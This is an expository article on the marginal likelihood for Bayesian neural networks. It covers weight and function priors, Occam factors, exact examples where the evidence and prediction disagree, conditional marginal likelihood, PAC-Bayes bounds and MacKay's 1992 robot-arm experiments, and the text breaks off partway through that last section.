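# Bayesian model evidence for neural networks: weight priors, the functions they imply, and prediction

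## Weights, functions and the marginal likelihood

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, whereas ordinary training finds a single value for each. The distribution starts as an assumption made before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then updates it on the training set, and the network's predictions average over the updated distribution. David MacKay and Radford Neal did much of the founding work in the 1990s.

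The same calculation also gives a single score for the whole model, called the marginal likelihood. This is the probability the model assigns to the observed data, averaged over the starting distribution of its weights. Researchers use it to compare architectures and to tune settings such as the strength of weight decay without held-out data, but they disagree about whether networks with a high marginal likelihood will predict well. One difficulty is that the starting distribution is defined over weights, while the data provide evidence only about the functions those weights compute, and a distribution that looks harmless over weights can imply a strange one over functions.

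### The basic objects

We write w for all the weights of a network together and f_w(x) for the network's output on the input x. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a matrix of weights and passes the results through a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

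The rest of the machinery is standard, and Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, lay it out for readers from either statistics or machine learning. The *weight prior* p(w) is the probability distribution over the weights before any data, usually independent Gaussians with mean zero. The *likelihood* p(D | w) is the probability of the data set D when the weights are w. In regression it usually comes from Gaussian noise around the network's output, and in classification from the class probabilities that the network produces. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*,

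p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D),

and the prediction for a new input x′, the *posterior predictive*, averages over it:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) write the negative log posterior under a Gaussian weight prior as the cross-entropy loss plus λw²/2, up to a constant, where λ is the *prior precision* (the inverse variance of the prior). This sum is the loss with weight decay, so ordinary training searches for the highest point of the posterior, while the Bayesian average covers the whole posterior.

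The denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. For one fixed model it only makes the posterior integrate to one, but it matters when comparing models. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, the Bayes factor, is the factor by which the data multiply the odds between them. The marginal likelihood can also be used to set *hyperparameters*, quantities such as λ that define the model or its prior and are not inferred along with the weights, by choosing the values that maximize it.

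### From weights to functions

The *function prior* is the distribution of the function f_w that a network computes when its weights w are drawn from the weight prior. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober et al., 2020) defines it formally as the image of the weight prior under the map from weights to functions. For very wide networks, the function prior approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

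In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov consider f(x) = w₀ + w₁x with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. Draws from this prior are straight lines with different slopes and intercepts, never quadratics. They even write that "the prior over parameters, in isolation, has no meaning", and they measured what one kind of weight prior implies for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images of handwritten digits. When every weight came from a Gaussian of standard deviation 1, one output of the untrained network had an average correlation, across draws, of 0.84 to 0.89 between two images of the same digit, and of 0.71 to 0.81 between images of different digits. At a standard deviation of 0.02, all the correlations were 0.96 or higher. The architecture and the prior together therefore made outputs more correlated for images of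 the same digit before any labels were used, and the width of the Gaussian changed the size of that difference.

The weights enter the likelihood only through the outputs f_w(x) on the training inputs. The marginal likelihood ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw is therefore the average of p(D | f) over functions drawn from the prior that p(w) implies. Different weight priors that imply the same function prior have the same marginal likelihood on every data set.

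Re-expressing the weights therefore changes neither the distribution over functions nor the marginal likelihood, provided the prior density changes to match. For example, take the model f(x) = wx, where the slope w has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. If v = 10w, the model becomes f(x) = (v/10)x. With a standard deviation of 10 on v, the slopes have the same distribution as before and the marginal likelihood is identical. With a standard deviation of 1 on v, typical slopes are ten times smaller, so the model is different even though the formula is the same. This point settled a small controversy about "flat" minima. Some researchers had argued that networks generalise better when the loss curves gently around the trained weights, and Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights can make the curvature as large as one likes. Smith and Le replied that anyone who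 rescales the weights must also rescale the prior precision, or the model changes, and that the marginal likelihood depends on the curvature only through its ratio to the prior precision, which then stays the same. They add that this invariance holds for the exact integral, but some changes of variable alter its usual Gaussian approximation.

### Many weight settings, one function

The map from weights to functions is very far from one-to-one. A hidden unit with incoming weights a, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes v·φ(a·x + b) to the next layer, where φ is the nonlinearity. Three kinds of change leave the function exactly as it was:

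- Swap two units in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the same terms in another order.
- In a tanh unit, flip the signs of a, b and v. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the two sign changes cancel.
- In a ReLU unit, multiply a and b by any positive number c and divide v by c.

In a network with a single hidden layer of M tanh units, at least M!·2^M weight settings give the same typical function, which is 1.31 × 10^254 settings for 128 units (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*). For ReLU units the number is infinite, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

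The density of an independent, zero-mean Gaussian prior with the same variance on every weight depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Swaps and sign flips don't change this sum, so all those copies have equal prior density, but rescaling does change it. For example, suppose a ReLU unit has no bias, one incoming weight of 1 and one outgoing weight of 1. Rescaling with c = 10 changes the weights to 10 and 0.1 without changing the function. The sum of squares rises from 2 to 100.01, and the density under a standard Gaussian prior falls by a factor of about 2 × 10^21. The density at a point in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how plausible the prior makes a function. That plausibility depends on the total probability of all the weight settings that compute the function or something close to it.

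Weight decay can fail to bring a network to the highest-density version of its own function. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, proved that exactly one rescaling of a given ReLU network has the smallest sum of squared weights. They computed it for trained image classifiers with 392 parameters and found that training with weight decay never reached it. Which of the equivalent networks training reaches is therefore partly an accident of optimisation.

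In principle, this redundancy does not harm prediction. Wiese and colleagues show that when the prior gives equivalent weight settings the same density, averaging over one representative of each function gives the full posterior predictive. They tried this on a network with three hidden layers of 16 tanh units, where each setting has about 2.58 × 10^54 equivalent copies, and the predictions had settled after 1,274 samples.

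Symmetry can cause larger errors in estimates of the marginal likelihood. If the symmetric copies of a posterior peak do not overlap, a method that measures the mass around only one of them misses the rest. For the 128-unit layer, it underestimates the log marginal likelihood by log(1.31 × 10^254), or about 585 in natural-log units. The shortfall grows with width, so unless corrected it would also distort comparisons between narrow and wide networks.

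### Three forms of the same number

The definition gives the first form:

log p(D) = log ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw.

In principle, the marginal likelihood can be estimated by drawing weights from the prior, computing the probability of the data under each draw, and averaging. Mattei (2019), in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, calls it the prior mean of the likelihood. Its definition does not involve a trained network.

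The product rule of probability gives the second form. For data points D_1 to D_n,

log p(D) = log p(D_1) + log p(D_2 | D_1) + … + log p(D_n | D_1, …, D_(n−1)).

Each term is the log posterior predictive probability of one data point, given the points before it. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, interpret the sum as the area under a learning curve, so a model scores highly if it predicts well after only a few examples. The individual terms depend on the order of the data, but for exchangeable data the total does not. Fong and Holmes, whose 2020 result Mattei surveys, proved an exact link with cross-validation. For each k from 1 to n, they take the average log predictive probability per held-out point over every possible choice of k held-out points, and the sum of these averages is the log marginal likelihood. This sum includes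 k = n, where the model predicts with no training data, and nearby values of k, where it has very little. Someone who cares only about the fully trained model would leave those terms out. Dropping the first several terms from the original sum over data points gives the log of the *conditional marginal likelihood*, the probability of the later data after the model has conditioned on the earlier data.

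For the third form, rearrange Bayes' rule into log p(D) = log p(D | w) − log [p(w | D) / p(w)], which holds for every w with nonzero prior density, and average both sides over the posterior:

log p(D) = (average of log p(D | w) over the posterior) − KL(posterior, prior).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under the first distribution of the log ratio of the two densities. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as the posterior concentrates in a region where the prior density is low. The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second penalizes the posterior's divergence from the prior.

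That penalty is the source of the *Occam factor*, the part of the marginal likelihood that shrinks as the posterior contracts from the prior. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) derives that, with one parameter and a reasonably compact posterior, the marginal likelihood is roughly the best achievable likelihood times the width of the posterior over the width of the prior. If the prior is 100 units wide and the data narrow the parameter to 1 unit, the Occam factor is about 1/100. Widening the prior to 1,000 units reduces it to about 1/1,000, even though the posterior, and hence every prediction, stays practically the same. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) notes that with K such parameters, the Occam factor is roughly the one-parameter factor raised to the K-th power.

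Broadening the prior far enough leads to the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which the simplest model wins whatever the data. Mattei shows this with a regression of New York's daily ozone concentration on wind speed, temperature and solar radiation. When the prior on the coefficients is extremely broad, the calculation favours leaving out all three variables. Three common automatic rules for setting the prior's width all gave much narrower priors than that, so the paradox is more a warning about careless widths than an objection to the whole method.

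Many weight settings compute the same function, so a KL divergence between weight distributions can include differences that don't affect predictions. Burt and colleagues show that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the weight distributions that produce them, and may be smaller. For the prior and the exact posterior, the two divergences are equal, because the ratio p(w | D) / p(w) is p(D | w) / p(D), which has the same value at every weight setting that computes the same function. The exact Occam penalty therefore depends only on the prior and posterior over functions. With an approximate posterior, the divergence over weights may be larger than the divergence over functions.

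### Ten tosses of a coin

A coin-tossing example shows all of this without approximation. One model fixes the probability of heads at 1/2, so it has no parameters to learn. The other treats the probability of heads, the bias θ, as unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. For a particular ordered sequence of n tosses with h heads, the second model's marginal likelihood is the integral of θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) over θ, which equals h!(n−h)!/(n+1)!.

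| Sequence of ten tosses | Fair coin | Uniform prior on the bias | Bayes factor | Probability of heads on toss 11 (fair; uniform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 2.7 for the fair coin | 1/2; 1/2 |
| 9 heads | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 9.3 for the uniform prior | 1/2; 5/6 |

Predicting the tosses one at a time gives the same numbers. Under the uniform prior, after h heads in n tosses, the next toss is heads with probability (h+1)/(n+2). For nine heads followed by a tail, the successive probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 9/10 for the ninth head, and then 1/11 for the tail. The first nine multiply to 1/10, so the full product is 1/10 × 1/11 = 1/110. If the tail comes first, the factors are 1/2 for the tail and 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and so on up to 9/11 for the heads, and the product is again 1/110.

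The third form splits the same score into a fit term and a KL penalty. With nine heads, the uniform prior gives an average log likelihood under the posterior of −3.74 and a KL term of 0.96, for a total of −4.70, the logarithm of 1/110. The fair coin has no KL penalty but fits much worse, at −6.93. With five heads, the best-fitting bias is 1/2, so both models have the same best fit, 1/1024, and the uniform prior scores lower only because of its Occam factor of 1024/2772, or 0.37.

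In the five-heads row, the marginal likelihood is 2.7 times higher for the fair coin, yet both models give heads a probability of 1/2 on the eleventh toss. If heads and tails alternate, starting with heads, the uniform-prior model gives each head a probability of 1/2, as the fair coin does, but gives the five tails 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and 5/11. Nearly two thirds of the gap in log marginal likelihood comes from the first four tosses, when a few results still move the model's predictions too far from 1/2. By the tenth toss the two models' predictions are almost the same, but the marginal likelihood still includes the early losses.

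Lotfi and colleagues base their critique on the distinction this row shows, between how probable the prior made the data and how well the trained model, meaning the posterior, predicts new data from the same source. They consider the marginal likelihood the right tool for measuring the first and only loosely connected to the second. However, Germain and colleagues proved in 2016, under an assumption about how heavy the tails of the log likelihood are, that among a set of models with equal prior odds, the one with the largest marginal likelihood has the strongest guarantee on its average log likelihood for unseen data. Mattei takes this as strong theoretical support for Bayesian model selection. But the guarantee is a lower bound on performance, and the model with the best lower bound may not predict best.

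## Two exact cases where the marginal likelihood and prediction disagree

If a model's output is linear in its unknown parameters, and both the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the marginal likelihood has a closed form. Lotfi and colleagues used two such models, with one and eighteen unknown parameters, to argue that a high marginal likelihood is weak evidence of good prediction. Because the marginal likelihood is exact in both models, any disagreement must come from the prior, the model or the difference between what the marginal likelihood measures and how well the model predicts.

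### A mean with a wider and wider prior

Suppose each observation is an unknown number u plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior on u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Call the number of observations n and their average x̄. The deviations of the observations from x̄ depend only on the noise, so s affects the marginal likelihood only through x̄. Before any data, x̄ has mean 0 and variance s² + 1/n, because u contributes s² and the averaged noise contributes 1/n. This gives

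log p(D) = C − ½ log(s² + 1/n) − x̄² / (2(s² + 1/n)),

where C doesn't depend on s. The posterior for u is Gaussian with mean n·x̄/(n + 1/s²) and variance 1/(n + 1/s²). The posterior predictive for a new observation has the same mean, and its variance is larger by 1, the variance of the noise.

With n = 100 and x̄ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Prior standard deviation s | Log marginal likelihood, relative to s = 1 | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
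|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −22.5 | 0.500 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| 10 | −1.8 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 100 | −4.1 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 1,000 | −6.4 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.1, a Bayes factor of about 61 against the wider prior. The predictive mean changes by 0.01 and the variance by 0.0001. If the true mean is exactly 1, the wider prior predicts slightly better, by about 0.00005 in log probability per new observation. Each further tenfold widening lowers the log marginal likelihood by another 2.3, without limit, and barely changes the predictions.

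The marginal likelihood and the predictions agree when the prior is too narrow. A prior of width 0.1 pulls the predictive mean halfway back to zero, and its marginal likelihood is very low. The marginal likelihood also penalises a prior that is too wide, even though such a prior does not harm the predictions once there are 100 observations.

The marginal likelihood and predictive accuracy can also rank models in opposite orders. One of the priors that Lotfi and colleagues tried has mean 2 and variance 0.07, so it is concentrated around the wrong value. On the 100 observations above, its log marginal likelihood is 1.9 higher than that of the prior with s = 1,000, a Bayes factor of nearly 7 in its favour. But it predicts worse, with a predictive mean of 1.125 against 1.000 for the wide prior.

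### A Fourier series with the wrong prior on its coefficients

The second case is closer to a neural network, since it has many weights and a prior that looks harmless. The model is a sum of sines and cosines,

f(x) = Σ a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx), with d running from 1 to D,

and D is its order. Lotfi and colleagues generated data from an order-9 series whose coefficients had standard deviation 1/d², so the fast waves were small. They sampled 100 inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and added noise of standard deviation 0.1. Then they compared an order-9 model, which contains the true function, with an order-3 model, which doesn't. Both had a standard Gaussian prior on every coefficient.

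The order-9 model fitted the true function much better than the order-3 model, whose curve was too simple. But the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9. (The values are positive because a density with such small noise can exceed 1.) On average over 200 random orderings of the data, order 9 predicted the next point better after about 50 points, but order 3 had the higher marginal likelihood until n = 297. Between those two sizes, choosing by marginal likelihood would have picked the model that predicts worse.

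The reason is that the order-9 prior puts most of its probability on functions far steeper than the real one. Functions drawn from the order-3 prior are typically too steep as well, but less so. The slope of f at any x has prior variance equal to the sum over d of d² times the variance of the coefficients at frequency d. With standard Gaussian coefficients, the slope's standard deviation is about 17 for order 9 and 3.7 for order 3, compared with about 1.2 under the process that generated the data.

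Lotfi and colleagues then gave the order-9 model the matched prior, with standard deviation 1/d² on the coefficients at frequency d. After 50 points, its predictions were nearly identical to those of the original order-9 model. It had the best marginal likelihood of the three models (about level with order 3) and the best score on the later data alone (about level with the original order-9 model). The two order-9 models have the same architecture, so the original's poor marginal likelihood came from its prior.

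Lotfi and colleagues also score only the last points, after conditioning on 85, and report 28.9 for order 9 and 11.45 for order 3. The 28.9 is probably a misprint for something near 13. It is the same figure that they print for the order-9 model's full marginal likelihood. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a single observation can add at most 1.38 to a log score, so the 15 or 16 remaining points cannot total more than about 22. A model that knew the true function would average 0.88 per point, or 13 to 14 in all. Order 9 very likely still scores higher than order 3, because the learning curves also show it ahead at that stage.

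### The area under a learning curve

A learning curve here plots the log probability a model assigns to the next data point against the number of points it has been conditioned on. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of these values, so it weights the first prediction as heavily as the last.

Suppose the first observation in the Gaussian example equals 1. Its log predictive density is then 4.0 lower under the prior with s = 100 than under the prior with s = 1, which accounts for nearly all of the total gap of 4.1 in log marginal likelihood. Every later difference is tiny. More data doesn't close the gap, but the gap matters less as the total log marginal likelihood grows in magnitude with n.

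In the Fourier case, the order-9 model loses heavily at the start, while the data are still narrowing down its eighteen coefficients from an unsuitable prior. The order-3 model loses a little on every point because it has no waves of frequency 4 to 9. At n = 100, order 3 leads by 24.9. For that gap to close at n = 297, order 9 must gain an average of about 0.13 per point in between. The crossover point therefore depends mostly on the size of the early loss, and a worse prior on the same nine frequencies would push it later.

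Lyle and colleagues defined training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior, and wrote that models which train faster will have a higher marginal likelihood. The identity behind this claim is exact, but it doesn't imply the claim. In the example with the two Gaussian priors, if the first five observations average 1, the posterior mean is 1.00 under the prior with s = 1,000 and 1.74 under the prior centred on 2 with variance 0.07. The first model learns faster but has the lower marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues made the same point with their own example, and noted that the claim assumes all models give the first data point the same probability.

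Lyle and colleagues did have evidence for a weaker claim. In linear regression with 15 informative and 15 useless features, the same model scored best on their estimates based on training losses and on the exact marginal likelihood. In small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the sum of the training losses correlated strongly with the test loss. That sum is not a marginal likelihood, because ordinary training doesn't produce the sequence of Bayesian posteriors. They presented the network results as preliminary. A network that learns faster can also still be less accurate in the end. In Lotfi and colleagues' tests on subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, GoogLeNet learned faster than ResNet-18 but was less accurate with more data.

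### Conditioning on part of the data

If the early terms cause the trouble, the obvious remedy is to drop them and use the conditional marginal likelihood. With a cut-off m, its logarithm is

log p(D_m, …, D_n | D_1, …, D_(m−1)) = Σ log p(D_i | D_1, …, D_(i−1)), with i running from m to n.

This is an ordinary marginal likelihood whose prior is the posterior from the first m − 1 points. It is easier to estimate by sampling, because weights drawn from that posterior fit the remaining data far better than weights drawn from the original prior. Unlike the full marginal likelihood, it depends on the order of the data, so Lotfi and colleagues average it over random orderings when the computation is feasible.

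In the Gaussian example, dropping the first observation shrinks the gap between s = 1 and s = 100 from 4.1 to about 0.1.

Fong and Holmes (2019) had already proposed essentially this quantity in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. In their cross-validation form of the log marginal likelihood, a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. Mattei also finds it a bit odd to count validation sets as large as the whole data set. Fong and Holmes suggest training the model on, say, 10% or 50% of the data before scoring begins, and reporting the score from this preparatory phase separately as an assessment of the prior.

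The test used polynomial regression on 100 points from a straight line. The intercept always had a very wide prior, while the prior variance of the other coefficients varied. The conditional columns show the models' scores after conditioning on 10 points, rescaled to 100 points.

| Degree of polynomial | Log marginal likelihood, variance 0.1 | Log marginal likelihood, variance 10,000 | Conditional, variance 0.1 | Conditional, variance 10,000 |
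|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.80 | −153.80 |
| 1 (true) | −155.57 | −160.81 | −150.39 | −150.91 |
| 2 | −156.12 | −166.93 | −150.94 | −152.30 |

With the wide prior, the marginal likelihood ranks the constant model first, although the data come from a sloping line. Conditioning on ten points is enough for the conditional score to rank the straight line first under both priors.

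Fong and Holmes proved that the log posterior predictive is the only scoring rule, up to a scale factor, whose running total is the same whatever the order of the data. The log marginal likelihood is this total, so it doesn't depend on the order. The conditional marginal likelihood does depend on which data points fall before the cut-off, and the analyst has to choose where to put the cut-off.

The conditional marginal likelihood is close to an ordinary validation score, but it scores the held-out points jointly. Lotfi and colleagues give an example with two equally probable weight settings and two held-out points. One setting gives the points probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. Scored separately, each point gets an average probability of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. Scored jointly, the result is 0.09, because whichever setting does well on the first point does badly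 on the second. A joint score therefore rewards a model that would go on learning correctly during the test, while a validation score treats the model as fixed. Lotfi and colleagues also use the conditional score to tune kernels and to rank image networks. For the networks, the score has to be approximated, and critics have disputed their code.

### What the PAC-Bayes guarantee covers

The guarantee that ties the marginal likelihood to performance on unseen data comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of predictors drawn at random from a distribution. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, start from a bound that holds at once for every distribution q over the parameters. It depends on q only through n times the average training loss under q, plus the KL divergence of q from the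 prior. When the loss is the negative log likelihood, the distribution that minimises this sum is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum is exactly −log p(D). If the loss on any point always lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

average over the posterior of the expected loss ≤ a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) · [1 − e^a (p(D)·δ)^(1/n)].

The right-hand side falls as p(D) rises, but it depends on p(D) only through its n-th root. The two priors in the Gaussian example differ by 4.1 in log p(D). With 100 observations, a drop of that size reduces the n-th root by only 4%.

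The left-hand side is the average loss from predicting with a single weight setting drawn from the posterior. A Bayesian would average the predictions over the posterior first and then compute the loss. In the example with two weight settings, a single draw has an average loss of 1.20 on either point, and the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged prediction's loss is never higher than the average loss of a single draw, so the bound covers it as well. The bound doesn't account for how much averaging helps, which can be a lot when the posterior contains different functions that fit the data equally well. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is usually the case for neural networks.

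The marginal likelihood can be written as a product of predictions, one for each data point, each averaged over the posterior given the earlier data. Lyle and colleagues showed that replacing the average with a single posterior draw at every step lowers the expected total log probability by the sum of the KL divergences between successive posteriors. Each divergence measures how much one data point changes the posterior.

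The guarantee also requires the prior to be fixed before seeing the data. Comparing k models weakens the bound as much as adding log k to the KL divergence would, which has little effect for a handful of models. Tuning a continuous hyperparameter to maximise p(D) compares infinitely many models, so the guarantee no longer applies.

A version of the bound over functions has had some empirical success. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile most measures of generalisation are, it rises when the labels are corrupted and ranks three standard image data sets correctly by difficulty. These results compare data sets under one model. The Fourier example shows a failure at a different task, choosing between models on one data set.

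### Whether the prior or the score is at fault

Defenders of the marginal likelihood can accept every number above. The score measures how probable a prior made the data, and the order-9 prior made these data improbable because it implied slopes of about 17 where the real ones were near 1. On this view, a disagreement between the score and the predictions is useful evidence that the prior is bad, and the right response is to revise it. The matched version did so and succeeded on both the score and the predictions.

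Lotfi and colleagues agree with much of this. They don't consider sensitivity to the prior a defect, and they give the orbit of Mercury as an example of a sound use of the marginal likelihood. General relativity has a higher marginal likelihood than explanations based on an undiscovered planet or orbital debris because it could have explained few other orbits. But they point out that people who choose between trained models usually do so because they don't know which prior is reasonable.

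The same disagreement appears in older work. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) describes the pattern in the Fourier curves as the "catch-up phenomenon", in which a complex model predicts worse at first and better later. Some Bayesians told its authors that this was "garbage in, garbage out" and that the models or priors needed changing. The authors agreed that anyone with better models should use them, but pointed out that a Bayesian who really believed the original priors would have to consider a substantial catch-up very unlikely before seeing any data, yet it happens in practice. This seems to me a good argument that the prior is wrong, as the defenders say, but weak support for their remedy of changing it, because a catch-up doesn't show what the right prior is. In the Fourier experiment, the matched prior was available only because the experimenters had generated the data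 themselves.

Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, make the related point that the prior implicitly fixes a notion of complexity that may not suit the task.

In *On Bayesian Model Selection* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), Kirsch separates two problems that the Fourier example combines. In a prior-data conflict, the prior puts little probability near the parameters that fit best. Models that differ only in their degree of conflict reach the same final loss at different speeds, so the conflict matters mainly when data are scarce. Under misspecification, no parameter setting reproduces the process that generated the data, and models level off at different losses however much data there is. The order-9 model with standard Gaussian coefficients has only a prior-data conflict, while the order-3 model is misspecified.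 When the model with the better final loss also has the worse prior, the learning curves cross, and the ranking depends on the amount of data. With unlimited data, the early terms of the marginal likelihood stop mattering, and the marginal likelihood, its conditional version and cross-validation all give the same ranking. Kirsch argues this without proving it, and adds that for flexible models such as neural networks, "enough data" may be an impractically large amount.

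The model that wins such a comparison may still be poor. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) notes that a model can have a high posterior probability just because the alternatives are worse, since that probability doesn't measure how far the model is from the truth.

Kirsch also doubts that the conditional marginal likelihood is the right score for someone who will train a model once and then use it unchanged. That person cares about the last point on the learning curve, which leave-one-out cross-validation estimates. The conditional marginal likelihood sums a stretch of the curve, so it suits a model that keeps learning as it predicts. Lotfi and colleagues replied that they had meant it as a small modification of the marginal likelihood, not as a replacement for cross-validation, and that their case against the full marginal likelihood rests on the exact experiments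 and doesn't need the conditional version.

Kirsch ran a Bayesian linear regression with 64 features and 500 training points. The true coefficients came from a Gaussian with mean 2, and the targets had no noise. The three models compared differed in the width of their Gaussian prior and in the noise they assumed, so all three were misspecified and had some conflict with the data. The marginal likelihood failed to identify the model that predicted best. The conditional score, with half the data used for conditioning, identified it only after about four fifths of the training points had been included. Kirsch also varied the size of the data set and the share held back for scoring, and the selected model changed with the combination. Kirsch concludes that all of these criteria, including those closest to cross-validation, can fail to predict generalisation, even in a linear model where all the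 integrals can be computed exactly.

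## MacKay's 1992 networks and the change of prior they prompted

In the Fourier experiment, Lotfi and colleagues could correct the prior because they had chosen the true coefficients themselves. This is harder with a neural network, because even someone who knows the function behind the data rarely knows which distribution over weights would make that function likely. MacKay (1992) ran into this problem in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, one of the first attempts to compare neural networks by marginal likelihood. His scores disagreed with his test errors, and he attributed the disagreement to the weight prior. When he changed the prior, they agreed.

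### A robot arm with two joints

The task was to predict where the end of a robot arm would be, given the angles of its two joints. With angles x₁ and x₂ and arm segments of length 2.0 and 1.3, the position is

y₁ = 2.0 cos x₁ + 1.3 cos(x₁ + x₂),
y₂ = 2.0 sin x₁ + 1.3 sin(x₁ + x₂).

MacKay added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 to both coordinates and trained on 200 examples, giving N = 400 target numbers. His networks had one hidden layer of tanh units and two linear outputs. A network with h hidden units has 5h + 2 weights and biases, or 52 for ten units and 102 for twenty.

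MacKay's shorter conference paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, compares a hundred trained networks of varying complexity on a single interpolation problem. One plot sets each network's test error against its training error, and the networks with the lowest training error do not predict best. A second plot sets the log marginal likelihood against the test error. If the marginal likelihood is a good guide, the points should slope downwards, with higher marginal likelihoods for networks with lower test error.

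Each point is one trained network, not one architecture. A network's posterior has many peaks, and each training run ends near one of them. MacKay measured the probability mass around that peak, so two networks of the same size can have different scores.

### The score, term by term

Training minimises

M(w) = βE_D + λE_W,

where E_D is half the sum of squared errors on the targets, E_W is half the sum of squared weights, β is the inverse variance of the noise and λ is the prior precision (MacKay writes α). Up to constants, M is the negative log of the likelihood times the prior. The marginal likelihood is the integral of e^(−M) over all k weights, multiplied by the normalising constants of the two Gaussians.

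For a network this integral has no closed form. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centred on its peak, with width set by the curvature there. Near the peak, M is roughly its minimum value plus ½ΔᵀAΔ, where Δ is the distance from the peak and A is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The integral of a Gaussian is known, and the log marginal likelihood comes out as a sum of four terms:

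- **Fit:** −βE_D + (N/2) log(β/2π), the log likelihood at the peak.
- **Prior density at the peak:** −λE_W + (k/2) log(λ/2π).
- **Curvature:** (k/2) log 2π − ½ log det A, the log volume of the posterior peak.
- **Equivalent peaks:** log(2^h h!), for the symmetric copies of the peak that the first section counted.

The second and third terms together make up the Occam factor. Write c_i for the curvature of βE_D along the i-th of k perpendicular directions in weight space. Then A has curvature λ + c_i in that direction, and the two terms combine into

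−λE_W − ½ Σ log(1 + c_i/λ).

A direction that the data determine 99 times more strongly than the prior does lowers the log evidence by ½ log 100, or 2.3. One that the data determine a hundred times more weakly than the prior lowers it by only 0.005. Extra weights therefore lower the log evidence noticeably only if the data have to determine them. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay's companion paper on curve fitting, the penalty grew when higher-degree polynomials were added to a model. It did not keep growing when more bumps of fixed width were added at closer spacing, because the extra bumps did not let the model produce any new kind of curve.

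The fourth term is 22 for ten hidden units and 56 for twenty.

The Laplace approximation is exact for models that are linear in their weights. For networks, its accuracy depends on how close the posterior is to a Gaussian around the peak. Barber and Bishop thought the existing techniques for comparing models had significant limitations, and in *Bayesian Model Comparison by Monte Carlo Chaining* they later returned to the robot arm with a sampling method that avoids the Gaussian assumption. Modern versions of the Laplace approximation for much larger networks need further approximations to A.

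### Setting the precision and the noise during training

The same formula gives values for λ and β. Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

2λE_W = Σ c_i/(λ + c_i).

The right-hand side is the number of well-determined parameters, γ. Each direction contributes a number between 0 and 1: 0.9 if the data's curvature is nine times the prior's, and 0.1 if it is a ninth. The derivative with respect to β gives 2βE_D = N − γ. Rearranged, these are rules for updating both quantities between rounds of training:

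prior variance 1/λ = (sum of squared weights)/γ,
noise variance 1/β = (sum of squared errors)/(N − γ).

The first rule estimates the variance of the weights as if there were only γ of them. Directions that the data don't determine stay near zero, so counting them would make the estimate too small. If 60 of 102 directions are well determined and the squared weights sum to 120, the estimated prior variance is 2, not 1.18. The second rule corrects the noise estimate much as dividing by N − 1 corrects a sample variance. Each well-determined parameter fits about one unit of noise, so the training errors are smaller than the true noise. For a network both rules are approximate, because they leave out how the curvature c_i changes as λ moves the peak.

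Choosing λ this way means picking the prior after seeing the data, which MacKay admits bothered him at first. He answers that the real prior is a mixture over all values of λ, and that a proper analysis would average over them. If the data determine λ sharply, using the single best value gives nearly the same result. The uncertainty in log λ is about √(2/γ), or 0.2 when γ is 50.

### Good networks with poor scores

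The first round of experiments used a single λ for all weights and biases. Test error tended to fall as marginal likelihood rose, as expected, but not consistently. Some networks had low test error but also low marginal likelihood, and their two layers had weights of very different typical sizes.

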